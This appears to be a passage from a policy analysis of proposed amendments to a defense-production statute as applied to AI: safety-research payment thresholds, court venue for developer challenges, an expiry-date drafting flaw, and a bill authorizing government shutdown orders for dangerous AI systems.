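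The bill would make larger payments for safety research easier in normal times. Congress would no longer have to authorize Title III purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single shortfall, though it would still have to provide the money. The government would have to notify the committees only of payments above $100 million, enough to rent about 4,600 chips for a year at $2.50 per chip-hour. But the bill would remove the president's power to waive the usual findings in an emergency.

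The subcommittee on emerging technology would study how AI and other technologies affect activities essential to national defense. The provisions that the Congressional Research Service describes would not give it power to order tests or research. Its findings could still help an agency explain why it needed a survey or testing contract, or weaken the case for a survey if they showed that the government already had adequate data.

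The bill would take away developers' choice of court by sending civil challenges to any action under the Act directly to the D.C. Circuit. That court upheld one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic after a California judge had struck down the other. An appeals court normally works from written records and does not hear witnesses, so a developer would find it harder to prove that officials had a hidden motive. A developer that waited for the government to enforce a subpoena could probably still raise its objections in district court, because the government would have brought the case.

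The new expiry date would do the most to make either kind of order last. Commerce could plan several years of reports, and an agency could sign a long research contract without expecting the Act to lapse every few months. The bill needs a small correction, however, because it sets the date by replacing "2026" with "2031" in the expiry clause. When the committee approved the bill, that edit would have produced September 30, 2031, but since the September stopgap it would produce December 11, 2031. With either date, a new president could still revoke an order the day after taking office.

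### A bill that names the power

A July 2026 bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order dangerous AI systems shut down. Under current law, the government would have to argue that such an order was an allocation of computing services or a valid use of export controls. The bill would grant the power explicitly, which would answer much of the objection that Congress had never authorized it. Congress would still have to provide separately for any power to make developers do safety research.
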